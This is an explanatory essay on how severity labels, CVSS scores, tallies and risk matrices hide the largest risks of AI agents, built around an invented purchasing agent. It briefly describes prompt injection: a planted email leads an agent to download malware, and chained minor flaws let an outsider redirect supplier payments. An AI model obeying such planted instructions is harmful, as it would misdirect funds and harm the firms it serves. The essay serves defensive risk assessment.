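# How severity ratings and counts can hide the largest risks of AI agents

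## From a security finding to a severity count

Security testers usually rate each flaw on a short scale, most often low, medium, high and critical, and then count the flaws at each level. They now do the same for AI agents, which are language models that act over many steps through tools such as email, code execution or payments. A flaw in an agent can therefore lead to a wrong payment or a deleted database as well as a wrong answer. The count is short, easy to compare with last quarter's, and often the only part of a long audit that a manager reads. But testers lose some information about a flaw each time they simplify it, first into a score or judgement, then into a named level, and finally into one more unit in a tally. Critics and defenders of the practice disagree about whether the discarded information is the part that concerns the largest losses.

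### Agents, and who finds their flaws

Definitions of "agent" vary, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses four working criteria instead of choosing one definition. The system must make consequential decisions without constant user input, pursue a high-level goal through at least three tool calls of its own, change things in its environment as well as talk, and handle vague instructions. The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, lists an agent's parts as at least one generative model and "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools. A flaw can be in any of these parts or in the permissions someone gave the agent.

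The best-known weakness of agents is prompt injection. An attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, and the model follows them as if its user had written them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which cyber agencies from five countries wrote together, gives the example of a phishing email whose text leads an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

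A finding is one recorded flaw or failure of an agent, and the record is usually detailed. *Reporting*, a chapter in version 4.2 of a web security testing guide from the non-profit OWASP, recommends including a title, an estimate of how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw, its impact, a risk level, instructions for reproducing it and a fix. Reports on agents contain similar details. The scanner in *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), which checks add-on "skills" for agents, records the location of the evidence, the affected files, the reasoning, a risk category, a severity level and a recommended fix.

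*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare organisation's own audit of nine virtual machines in March 2026. The four high-severity findings were all exposed credentials or configuration files with loose permissions. The four medium-severity findings were settings files scattered through working folders, and at least one of these files contained access tokens. Repairs followed the severity labels. Automated procedures fixed all four high-severity findings the same day, while the published table lists the medium-severity ones as still open.

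Other findings come from red teams, people an organisation asks to attack its systems, and a growing number come from software. *AgentLens* (2026) presents a tool that traces routes through an agent's code to security-critical operations. Across five agents, it found 70 such routes and 44 validated vulnerabilities in about three hours and twenty minutes of running time. A scan discussed in *Auditable Agents* (2026) covered six open-source agent projects and raised 617 findings. The scanner rated 269 of them, or 44%, as critical, but put only 134 of the 617 in its highest tier of confidence. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) sorts 469 advisories by severity. Advisories are public notices that warn users of a flaw in a product, and all 469 concern flaws whose fixes carry a public credit to an AI agent.

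Managers don't read 617 records. Version 4.1 of OWASP's *Reporting*, an earlier edition of the chapter, says executives will probably have time only for the summary, so it limits the summary to one page, with charts of the risk level. *Security Assessment Report Template* likewise offers an optional chart of findings by severity level. That chart is a severity tally, a summary that counts the findings in each band. Buyers of agents often have little else to go on. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of the 30 products they indexed.

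### Severity and risk

Severity is how bad the consequences of a flaw would be if someone exploited or triggered it. Risk combines severity with the likelihood of harm in a given setting. Suppose two firms run the same agent with the same flaw, which would let an attacker empty an account of the same size at either firm. One firm's agent reads email from anybody, while the other's sits on a network that no outsider can reach. The flaw is equally severe at both firms, but the risk is much higher at the first.

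Publishers of severity ratings acknowledge that severity is not the same as risk. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10 and groups the scores into severity bands, such as High for 7.0 to 8.9. The *Vulnerability Metrics* page of the US government's National Vulnerability Database states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". According to version 4.1 of the OWASP chapter, testers should state that severity is an input to the client's own risk management, and admit that they do not understand the threats the client faces or what an attack would cost the business.

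Charts tend to leave out this caution. The column beside each finding is headed "Severity" in version 4.1 and "Risk Level" in version 4.2, but the entry can be "High" in both. A scale can also rank something other than severity or risk. The scanner in *Securing the AI Agent* sorts add-ons into normal, suspicious and malicious, and the middle level largely reflects doubt about the add-on author's intent. A reader who sees only a bar chart with three or four colours cannot tell which of these quantities the colours represent.

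The gap between severity and risk is probably wider for agents than for ordinary software. In its request, NIST asked how threats vary with model capability, tool use, deployment method and use case. Most of these factors are not part of the flaw itself, and a tester who examines an agent before deployment can only guess at them.

### What arithmetic the labels allow

Low, medium, high and critical form an ordinal scale, meaning that the levels have an order but no defined distance between them. The term comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) classified scales by how freely they can be renumbered without changing what they express. Any renumbering of an ordinal scale that keeps the order works as well as the original, so the numbers show only the order of the levels.

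| Scale | What the numbers fix | Renumbering that changes nothing | Statistics it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Any one-to-one swap | Number of cases, most common class | Football players' numbers |
| Ordinal | Order | Any that keeps the order | Median, percentiles | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Equal differences | x′ = ax + b, with a above 0 | Mean, standard deviation | Temperature in Celsius |
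| Ratio | Equal ratios, with a true zero | x′ = ax, with a above 0 | Standard deviation divided by mean | Length, weight, counts |

Each scale also permits everything in the rows above it. A statistic or claim is valid on a scale if it still holds after the renumbering in the third column. For example, "This flaw outranks that one" still holds on an ordinal scale.

Severity labels rank findings, but they don't establish that two mediums equal one high. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, collects the numbers people assign to a five-level scale from very low to very high. In one common version the levels are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so two mediums add up to 6 and a high is only 4. In another, each level is double the last, so a medium is 4, a high is 8, and two mediums equal one high. If each level were ten times the last, two mediums would add up to a fifth of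 a high. All three versions keep the same order, so the labels alone give no basis for choosing between them.

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had human testers and AI agents attack a university network. They scored the findings by adding up 8 points for each critical vulnerability, 5 for a high, 3 for a medium, 2 for a low and 1 for an informational one, so two medium vulnerabilities score 6 and one high scores 5. They modelled the weights on bug bounty payouts, which is a defensible way to score testers. But a manager who used the same weights to judge a system would be making the much stronger claim that two medium flaws threaten the firm more than one high flaw does.

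The equation is meaningful only under two assumptions that the severity labels don't contain. The first is a common unit, such as the expected loss in dollars from a typical flaw at each level, with the loss for high twice the loss for medium. The second is that losses add up, so that two flaws in the same system together do as much damage as the sum of what each would do alone.

The problem with a severity tally is easy to miss because part of the tally is sound. Counting is a ratio scale, which Stevens calls the foremost one, so six low findings are twice as many as three. But these ratios hold only within a severity level, and the tally doesn't define how many low findings equal one high finding.

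Stevens was less strict than his followers. He acknowledged that psychologists routinely averaged ordinal data, allowed the practice "a kind of pragmatic sanction" because it often led to fruitful results, and saw no good purpose in banning it. But he wrote that the averages are in error to the extent that the intervals between levels are unequal. The usefulness of a severity total therefore depends on how much worse one level is than another. If a critical flaw typically does four times as much damage as a low one, adding up points distorts the total only a little, but if it does ten thousand times as much, the total is close to meaningless.

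Many statisticians went further and rejected the idea of permitted statistics. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, argue that scale type depends on the question someone asks and is not fixed by the data. Their best example is a conference raffle in which one number was correctly used in three ways. Guests got tickets numbered from 1 in order of arrival, and the winning number was 126. One guest checked it against her ticket, which is a nominal use, then treated it as a count when she remarked that there did not seem to be 126 people in the room. One of the two statisticians, who held number 56, saw that he had arrived too early to win, which is an ordinal use. Their main objection to banning statistics by scale type is that the bans do not work, since analysts have repeatedly got useful results from forbidden calculations.

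That is a good argument against telling a security team that it may never add up severity points. If a team's weighted score has tracked its actual losses over some years, the team can reasonably keep using it, whatever Stevens's table allows. The argument gives less support to the equation itself. Velleman and Wilkinson also hold that after reaching a conclusion, an analyst should check whether the data can reasonably be treated as the kind of scale the conclusion requires. "Fix the high before the mediums" requires only that the ratings have an order. To conclude that "this agent is safer than it was in spring, because its score fell from 40 to 26", somebody has to show that the steps between ratings are roughly equal and that the losses they represent can be added.

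### Tail risk

The steps between levels matter most when a few outcomes are far worse than the rest. Tail risk is the part of total risk that comes from rare outcomes with very large losses. For example, a shop might lose $20 a day to shoplifting, or $7,300 a year, and also have a 1 in 200 chance each year of a fire that would cost $2 million. Averaged over many years, the fire costs $10,000 a year, more than the shoplifting. But there is about a 95% chance that ten years of accounts will contain thousands of thefts and no fire, so an owner who counted incidents would spend the whole security budget on preventing theft.

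### The purchasing agent

An invented case will make this concrete. A company runs a purchasing agent that has a mailbox, a supplier database and a payment tool. It reads suppliers' messages, keeps their records up to date and pays their invoices. An audit of the agent ends in this summary:

| Critical | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The high-severity finding is a crash that stops the agent, and with it all purchasing, until someone restarts it. One medium-severity finding is that the agent obeys instructions in incoming email. Another is that it can change a supplier's bank details without asking anyone to confirm. One low-severity finding is that notices about such changes go to a mailbox nobody reads. The other six findings are unremarkable.

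Each rating is defensible by itself. The crash is certain to disrupt work. Obeying an emailed instruction moves no money unless the agent can carry out something harmful, the missing confirmation matters only if someone wants to make a bad change, and a misdirected notice looks like a minor administrative error. The auditor rated the flaws one at a time, as auditors normally do, but three of them in sequence would let an outsider redirect a supplier's payments.

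The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar scenario, in which a procurement agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a "low-risk tool" in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and then alters contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert.

The summary's total score depends heavily on the weight given to each severity level. With the weights that Lin and colleagues used, the ten findings score 26 points, more than three critical findings would score. If each level is instead worth ten times the one below it, starting from 1 for a low, the ten findings score 136 and a single critical scores 1,000. The median finding is a low, which is a legitimate statistic under Stevens's rules but of no use here.

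The company's finance director has the one-page summary and must decide whether the agent keeps its access to the payment tool. What can the director learn from the counts 0, 1, 3 and 6 about how much money the company could lose?

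## How CVSS turns a flaw into a number and a band

When an auditor calls a flaw "medium", the word is often based on a number, and that number often comes from CVSS. A US government advisory council commissioned the system in 2003, according to *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022). In 2005 it passed to FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, a non-profit whose CVSS committee still maintains it. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System SIG* page lists version 4.0, released in November 2023, as the current one. Many published scores still use version 3.1, from 2019, which has an explicit equation and is easier to start with.

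### Eight judgements about one flaw

A version 3.1 score starts with eight base metrics, which are multiple-choice judgements about the flaw. The table lists the possible answers, the weight CVSS gives each one, and one reasonable rating of an example flaw, the purchasing agent's tendency to obey instructions in incoming email.

| Base metric | What the rater judges | Answers and weights | Email flaw |
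|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | How close the attacker must get | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 | Network |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether the attack needs special preparation or knowledge | Low 0.77, high 0.44 | Low |
| Privileges required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 | None |
| User interaction (UI) | Whether another person must take part | None 0.85, required 0.62 | None |
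| Scope (S) | Whether the damage crosses a security boundary | Unchanged, changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality (C) | How much secret information leaks | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 | None |
| Integrity (I) | How much data the attacker can alter | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 | Low |
| Availability (A) | How far the system stops working | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 | None |

Anyone who can send an email can attempt this attack, without an account or an employee's help. The auditor treats the agent and its supplier records as one system, so the scope does not change. Only the integrity rating is doubtful. The auditor rates the loss as low, reasoning that the flaw by itself lets an outsider alter some records.

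The eight answers, abbreviated and written in a row, form a vector string, in which AV:N stands for a network attack vector and I:L for a low integrity loss. Readers of the string can see and dispute each judgement. The score alone does not show these judgements, because 2,592 possible strings share 101 possible scores, from 0.0 to 10.0.

### The version 3.1 equation

The equation adds a number for impact to a number for exploitability, meaning how easily an attacker could use the flaw. For the email flaw it runs as follows:

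- Combined loss = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A) = 1 − 1 × 0.78 × 1 = 0.22
- Impact = 6.42 × 0.22 = 1.412
- Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887
- Score = 1.412 + 3.887 = 5.299, rounded up to 5.3

A score of 0.1 to 3.9 is Low, 4.0 to 6.9 is Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is High and 9.0 to 10.0 is Critical, so the email flaw is Medium.

*CVSS v3.1 Equations*, a page of the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), gives a different impact formula for flaws that change scope. Impact becomes 7.52 × (L − 0.029) − 3.25 × (L − 0.02)¹⁵, where L is the combined loss. The rater then multiplies the sum of impact and exploitability by 1.08 and caps the result at 10. The weights for low and high privileges also rise, to 0.68 and 0.5.

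Almost three quarters of the email flaw's 5.3 points come from ease of attack. So a CVSS score measures more than severity in the sense of how bad the consequences would be. It also includes ease of attack, which is one factor in how likely an attack is, but leaves out the others, such as whether anybody wants to attack this company.

CVSS also gives the three kinds of loss equal weight. The purchasing agent's crash is rated a high loss of availability and scores 7.5. A flaw that let the same outsider rewrite every supplier record would be rated a high loss of integrity and would also score 7.5.

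Small changes of judgement move the email flaw a long way:

| Judgement | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 5.3 | Medium |
| Attack complexity high, because the model obeys planted instructions only some of the time | 3.7 | Low |
| Integrity loss high, because the agent can alter any supplier's details | 7.5 | High |
| Integrity loss high and scope changed, because the damage reaches the payment system | 8.6 | High |

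None of these readings is silly. The auditor has to pick one, and the summary chart keeps only the band.

### What version 4.0 changed

Version 4.0 drops the scope metric. The rater now records losses to the vulnerable system, which contains the flaw, separately from losses to subsequent systems, meaning anything else an attacker harms through it. For the purchasing agent, the vulnerable system is the agent, and the payment service is a subsequent system. This split suits agents better because much of the damage an agent can do happens in the systems its tools reach. Version 4.0 also adds a metric for conditions that must already hold in the target before an attack can work, bringing the number of base metrics to eleven.

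FIRST also abandoned the equation in version 4.0. Its specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, sorts about 15 million possible vectors into 270 groups. Experts compared sample vectors from the groups, and FIRST used the comparisons to rank the groups from least to most severe. Experts then decided where in the ranking each band should begin, and FIRST spread the groups in each band across that band's scores. A calculator distributed with Debian Linux therefore classifies a vector in six ways, looks up its score in a table, and makes a small adjustment for differences within the group.

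With the same judgements as before, the email flaw scores 6.9 in version 4.0, the highest score that still counts as Medium. If the auditor also records a high integrity loss in the payment service, the flaw moves into the High band.

Two optional sets of metrics adjust the result. The threat metric records whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, only sample attack code exists, or neither is known. The environmental metrics let an organisation replace any base answer with one that fits its set-up, and state how much confidentiality, integrity and availability matter to it. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* overview also lists supplemental metrics, such as safety and ease of recovery, which add information without changing the score.

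When a rater leaves the threat and environmental metrics blank, CVSS assumes the worst for each. The email flaw's 6.9 therefore assumes that the flaw is under active attack at a company where integrity matters greatly. The score drops to 5.5 if only sample attack code exists, and to 2.7, which is Low, if nobody has reported an attack or published code. This could easily mislead a company that audits its own agent, because a flaw that only the auditor knows about has no public record of attacks. A rater who applies the metric literally would mark it down to Low, even though public demonstrations of the same trick on other agents would help an attacker.

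The worst-case defaults also limit what a company can do with the environmental metrics. A company with little at stake can lower its score by saying so, but one with far more at stake than usual cannot raise its score by declaring integrity highly important, because that is already the default.

### The Carnegie Mellon critique

The best-known criticism of CVSS came from Jonathan Spring, Eric Hatleback, Allen Householder, Art Manion and Deana Shick of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They published *Towards Improving CVSS* in 2018 and *Time to Change the CVSS?* in 2021. Manion also sat on FIRST's CVSS committee.

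They objected to the arithmetic because the equation treats "low" and "high" loss, which are ordinal categories, as quantities. CVSS defines low only as "some loss" and high only as "total loss", which gives no basis for weighting high about two and a half times as much as low (0.56 against 0.22). The equation then combines these weights with weights for unrelated things such as the attacker's distance. According to Mell and colleagues, the 2021 article compares this to claiming that "faster + fastest = 6". Manion made fun of the arithmetic in a 2019 talk, *Modifying CVSS for ICS and Other Meaningful Uses*. He took a score of 7.4, rounded it, doubled it, and kept adding, subtracting and dividing until he reached 11, which the same steps produce from any starting score.

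They also complained that FIRST never explained the formula. Mell and colleagues later described how it was developed. Between 2014 and 2015, committee members sorted a set of real flaws into five levels: Low, MedLow, MedHigh, High and Critical. FIRST then hired mathematicians to find an equation whose scores would land in the matching bands. The mathematicians could not make every flaw fit, so the specification allows an "acceptable deviation" of 0.5 points. The decimal in a score like 5.3 therefore comes more from fitting an equation to the experts' labels than from measurement.

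Manion thought the worst problem was how people used the scores. In the TechTarget interview *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*, he described a base score as a theoretical worst case that users are supposed to adjust. He said they instead took the "free base score candy" and treated it as a risk assessment. As an example of the harm, he described a safety-critical machine whose owner would much rather lose secrets than have the machine stop, although the equation weighs the two losses equally. The 2021 article similarly criticized CVSS for ignoring danger to human life, for instance from a flawed medical device.

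Adjusting base scores for threat and environment can greatly reduce the number of flaws rated High. *Desperately Seeking Severity* (Manion, 2017) reports results from Manion's group at Carnegie Mellon, which filled in all the optional metrics of version 2, an earlier edition of CVSS. On base scores, 47% of the flaws it scored were High. After the adjustments, 8% were High and 62% were Low.

The payment card industry's rule, which FIRST mentions in its version 3.1 user guide, allows no flaw that scores 4.0 or more, so a tenth of a point can decide whether a system passes. Manion called it "madness" to argue about moving a score across such a boundary in order to comply.

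Security consultant Dave Aitel (2019) summed up the critique in a mailing-list post, *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever*. He called CVSS a buggy way of compressing complicated judgements onto a number line. He accepted that some information would be lost, but said nobody had shown that CVSS kept the useful part.

### Testing the equation against its makers

Mell and colleagues set out to test at least part of that. Spring, the critique's lead author, was the study's second author and one of its twelve raters. All twelve were members of the CVSS committee.

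The researchers took the 66 vectors that occurred most often in NVD, which covered 90% of its flaws with version 3.1 scores. A program showed each expert two vectors at a time, and the expert marked them as equal or marked one as more severe or much more severe. The experts needed three and a half hours on average. An algorithm then combined the twelve rankings by vote into one, with 16 levels of severity. The researchers then looked for the set of scores that fit this ranking and was closest to the real CVSS scores.

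The real scores differed from that set by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. Of the 66 vectors, 65 fell in the band that the experts' ranking implied. The exception scored 6.8 (Medium) but should have scored about 7.2 (High).

This is good evidence that the equation does what its makers wanted, at least for common flaws, but it supports less than the small error figures suggest. The researchers counted any set of scores as agreeing with the experts if it kept the experts' order and left a minimum gap wherever they had said "much more severe". From the sets that qualified, the researchers deliberately chose the one nearest to CVSS. The test therefore checked the order of the scores but hardly tested the distances between them. Mell and colleagues agree that such arithmetic is invalid in most cases, but call it acceptable if people use the scores only to rank flaws. Stevens would not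 have objected to that use, but it does not justify averaging the scores or adding them up across an audit.

The study also found only that the scores agree with opinion. It did not compare them with money lost or systems compromised, and it did not cover the other 2,430 vectors that score above zero. Unusual flaws, which agents may well produce, are more likely to have one of those vectors.

Voting also hid a fair amount of disagreement. On average, two experts gave different answers for 22.5% of the pairs of vectors, and for 14.4% they ranked the two vectors in opposite orders. One expert, who had worked unusually fast, repeated the exercise and contradicted their first answers on 27.9% of pairs. Another had entered every judgement backwards, which the researchers noticed and corrected. A vote among twelve CVSS maintainers can outweigh such errors, but few audits have access to a group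 like that.

### Whether raters agree

For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues recruited 196 people who rated flaws with CVSS at work and gave each of them written descriptions of four flaws from a set of eight.

One of the eight was an old bug in Adobe Acrobat that let a malicious PDF run an attacker's code. In its examples, FIRST classifies the attack as local because the bug is in a program on the victim's computer, and scores it 7.8. About 40% of the raters chose "network", presumably because such files usually arrive by email or from a website, and that answer raises the score to 8.8. A similar share thought the scope changed. A rater who made both choices and otherwise followed FIRST would reach 9.6, which is Critical.

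Raters split about 60 to 40 on scope for every flaw where Wunder and colleagues examined it. One participant said asking ten people about scope gets you "10 coin tosses". Years of experience made no measurable difference. Raters who consulted the official documents during their work did somewhat better, but about 30% of the sample had never read them.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of their original flaws again, mixed in with two new ones. Of them, 68% put at least one original flaw in a different band from before. Each person had two chances to change, so the share of repeated ratings that changed band was lower, at 43% (51 of 118). That is still a lot for the same person reading the same description.

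The researchers chose flaws and metrics that experts already found troublesome, so these figures probably overstate the disagreement about a typical flaw. But the study may also have made CVSS look more consistent than it is. Wunder and colleagues concentrated on attack vector, user interaction and scope because these depend least on where the software runs. Participants complained of missing context between three and nine times for each of those metrics, and 67 times for the impact metrics. An agent's impact depends almost entirely on its tools and permissions, so people rating agents will have to rely on the metrics that Wunder's participants found hardest to score without more information.

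Some of the test cases also resemble the purchasing agent's minor findings. One was a missing cookie setting that does no damage by itself but would make another attack easier. It scores 6.1 in NVD, the same as one of the actual attacks in the study. Some participants thought it should score 0, since it was only a missing safeguard. Another participant thought the calculated score for a case like this was too high and chose "physical" as the attack vector just to lower it to Low. FIRST lets raters score several flaws together as a chain, but only if someone has noticed that the flaws can be combined.

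Disagreements between organisations can be just as large. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, complains in *CVSS is dead to us* that the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave a score of 9.1 to a flaw that curl's own security team had rated Low. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for JetBrains s.r.o. as of 06/28/2026* (2026) compares the metric values chosen by JetBrains, a software company, with those chosen by NIST, which runs the database. The two matched on 228 of 320 values, or 71.3%. For one flaw, JetBrains rated the attack complexity as high and the scope as changed, while NIST rated the complexity as low and the scope as unchanged.

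### Severity, risk and the charge of misuse

FIRST answers much of this by saying that people expect too much of a CVSS score. Its *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) has a section headed "Measures Severity, not Risk". The version 3.1 documents had already made this point, as *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities*, from INCIBE-CERT at Spain's cybersecurity institute, notes. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* explains how organisations that receive base scores should add threat and environmental information.

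Practitioners have made the same defence more bluntly. In the thread *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever* (2019), one subscriber replied to Aitel that using a base score in a vacuum was a "vulnerability management 101 problem" and no fault of CVSS. Jerry Gamblin of Cisco told CyberScoop, a security news site, that most complaints come from people who try to use CVSS as a complete solution. Another expert in the article recommended estimating the risk roughly and called weeks spent on precise numbers "a fool's errand".

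Most users seem to support CVSS. At least three quarters of the participants in Wunder's survey found it useful, although a large majority also agreed that scores depend on who calculates them. The survey included only current users, so it missed anyone who had given up on CVSS. Even so, the participants knew its faults from daily work and wanted to keep it. A shared set of questions gives a vendor and a customer something specific to argue about, and even Manion granted that a dispute over whether a flaw is reachable from the network can be useful.

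The charge of misuse is fair according to FIRST's documents, but it is less convincing as a defence of the whole system, because adjusting a score takes work. NVD publishes base scores but does not supply threat or environmental assessments. Among Wunder's participants, 70% wanted to adapt base scores with at least one optional set of metrics, but only 55% used the optional scores at work. If many trained users rely on the base score alone, a finance director reading a one-page summary is unlikely to look beyond it.

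### Which criticisms version 4.0 answers

Version 4.0 deals best with the complaint about the formula. It uses experts' ranking of groups, an ordinal method with an ordinal result, and FIRST has described the procedure. But the output is still a number with a decimal point, and users can still average it.

Version 4.0 removes the scope metric, which confused raters most, and has them score harm to other systems directly, which is clearer. The Wunder study used version 3.1, so it cannot show whether raters score this harm more consistently under the new version. Version 4.0 also lets users record a threat to human safety, which partly meets the objection about medical devices.

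To distinguish severity from risk, FIRST mainly changed the labels. A score from base metrics alone is now called CVSS-B, one with threat information CVSS-BT, one with environmental information CVSS-BE, and one with both CVSS-BTE. A careful reader can now tell whether anyone has added context, but severity tallies usually omit both the label and the vector. The Carnegie Mellon group wanted a more drastic change and went on to develop SSVC, a decision tree that ends in an action instead of a score.

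No version of CVSS records how much money a flaw could cost. Suppose two companies run the same purchasing agent, and a forged email could redirect $50,000 at one and $50 million at the other. A rater could reasonably record a high integrity loss in the payment service at both, and might answer every other question identically. The two flaws would then have the same vector, score and band, which is an extreme case of what risk analysts call range compression. AIVSS, OWASP's scoring system for agents, starts from a CVSS score, so it would start from the same number for both companies.

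## What is lost when risks are sorted into a few levels

Range compression is a much older problem than CVSS. Engineers, armies and hospitals have long sorted risks into a few levels, and risk analysts have argued for years about the damage this does. They argue mostly about the risk matrix, a grid of likelihood levels against severity levels in which each cell has a priority, usually shown as a colour. An auditor who wants to report risk as well as severity must also consider likelihood, and a matrix is a popular way to do that.

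The levels can be vague or exact. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* gives examples ranging from words such as "remote" to numbers such as one to ten deaths. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, reproduces a US Army matrix that numbers likelihood from 1 (almost never) to 5 (almost certain) and severity from 1 (negligible) to 4 (catastrophic). Each cell's score is 0.4 times the likelihood number plus 0.6 times the severity number. Wall found no explanation for these numbers. Under this formula, an unlikely catastrophe and an almost certain loss of the second-lowest severity both score 3.2, and both cells are orange.

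### Cox's theorem

The best-known critic of these grids is the risk analyst Tony Cox. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, asked how someone would have to colour a matrix for the colours to agree with a calculation of risk as likelihood times severity. A blog post, Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, goes through the reasoning. Both axes run from 0 to 1, and the colours are green, yellow and red. Cox sets three conditions:

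- Weak consistency: every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- Betweenness: a small rise in likelihood and severity cannot take a risk straight from green to red.
- Consistent colouring: risks of equal size have the same colour. No grid can manage this everywhere, so Cox requires it only of the red and green cells.

On a grid of likelihood against severity, risks of equal size lie on a downward-sloping curve (likelihood × severity = constant). The cell borders are horizontal and vertical, so these curves cut through cells instead of following their borders.

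Under weak consistency, a red cell cannot share a border with a green one. The curve of equal risk through the middle of that border would have part of the green cell above it and part of the red cell below it, so some green risks would be larger than some red ones. Red cells also cannot appear in the bottom row or the left column. The curve for a very small risk passes through every cell in that row and column, including the green cell in the bottom left corner, so a red cell there would contain risks smaller than some green ones. A weakly consistent matrix therefore needs at least three colours.

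Cox's theorem says that if a matrix meets all three conditions, its left column and bottom row are entirely green, and the second column and second row contain no red. For a three-colour grid with four levels on each axis, only one colouring is left:

| Likelihood | Lowest severity | Second | Third | Highest severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| Third | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
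| Second | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| Lowest | Green | Green | Green | Green |

The bottom row makes the least likely risks green however severe they are, which is correct on Cox's axes. If the levels are equally wide, the lowest likelihood level ends at 0.25, and severity cannot exceed 1, so no risk in that row is larger than 0.25. The smallest red risk is 0.5 × 0.5, which is also 0.25. No risk in the bottom row is therefore larger than a red one, but this holds only because severity has a maximum.

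Cox lists four limitations of risk matrices. They have poor resolution, and a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. They can give a smaller risk a higher rating than a larger one. They are a bad basis for dividing up a safety budget, because a good division also depends on things the matrix leaves out, such as the cost of each fix. And their inputs are ambiguous enough that two people can give opposite ratings to the same risk.

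### Compression and reversal in numbers

A risk matrix can easily put risks of very different sizes in the same cell. Cox calls this range compression and counts it under poor resolution. Suppose the owner of the purchasing agent defines "unlikely" as a 1% to 10% chance in a year and "major" as a loss of $100,000 to $1 million. A 1% chance of losing $100,000 has an expected loss of $1,000 a year, and a 10% chance of losing $1 million has an expected loss of $100,000 a year. Both risks go in the same cell, although the second expected loss is a hundred times the first.

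The second kind of error is rank reversal, in which the smaller risk gets the higher rating. Krisper retells an example of Cox's that uses a matrix from a US military standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both leaks arguably belong in the highest frequency level. The first machine is rated a medium risk because an ounce is a negligible spill, while the second is rated a high risk because ten pounds is a more serious one. But the first machine loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second. The error occurs because the top frequency level includes both once a week and 840 times a week.

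### When rare events are the severe ones

A matrix can do worse than misplace a few risks. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain an example in which Cox used a grid of only four cells. If likelihood and severity are both low, the risk is Low. If both are high, it is High, and the two mixed cells are Medium. Cox then supposed that likelihood falls steadily as severity rises, so that likelihood = z − severity for some constant z. With z at 0.75 and the border between low and high at 0.5 on each axis, five sample risks look like this:

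| Severity | Likelihood | Severity × likelihood | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.090 | Medium |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |

Every risk labeled Low has a value of at least 0.125, and every risk labeled Medium has a lower value. Someone who used the labels to pick the larger of a Low and a Medium risk would always be wrong. A coin toss would be right half the time, which is why Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases.

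Cox's assumption that severe events are rarer is often realistic. Vatanpour and colleagues expect it to hold in many, if not most, of the settings where people use matrices, because safety work makes serious hazards rarer. The same is probably true of agents. If the purchasing agent sent large payments to the wrong supplier every week, its owner would repair it or switch it off within days, but the agent might go on misspelling addresses for years. The failures that remain are likely to be either mild and frequent or severe and rare.

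The most severe risk in the table is also the smallest, and its label overrates it, so the example doesn't show that matrices always underrate catastrophes. Severity in the example never exceeds 0.75, so a rare event cannot be severe enough to offset its low likelihood. If the loss could grow a thousandfold while its likelihood fell tenfold, the severe event would be the larger risk, and the same label could badly underrate it. A reader who has only the labels cannot tell whether they overrate or underrate the most severe risk.

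Vatanpour and colleagues also looked for the problem in real data, using Canadian figures on twelve infections that a blood transfusion can pass on. The more severe infections tended to be rarer (a rank correlation of −0.81). Calculated risks in the Low cells of their matrix ranged from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold difference. But the colours were in the right order, and the researchers got a reversal only after adding four artificial data points generated from a curve fitted to the real ones. They concluded that the problem was real but limited in practice. This is only mildly reassuring, because almost all of the twelve infections fell in the Low cells, which left little opportunity for a reversal.

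### Thirty matrices from the oil industry

In *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (2014), Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel examined how well oil companies use risk matrices, which are common in the industry. They searched the Society of Petroleum Engineers' papers for the term and got 527 results. They kept papers from 2000 or later that both recommended a matrix as best practice and showed one in use. Removing repeated examples left 30 papers. Every matrix in them broke at least one of Cox's rules, even though these should have been some of the industry's better ones.

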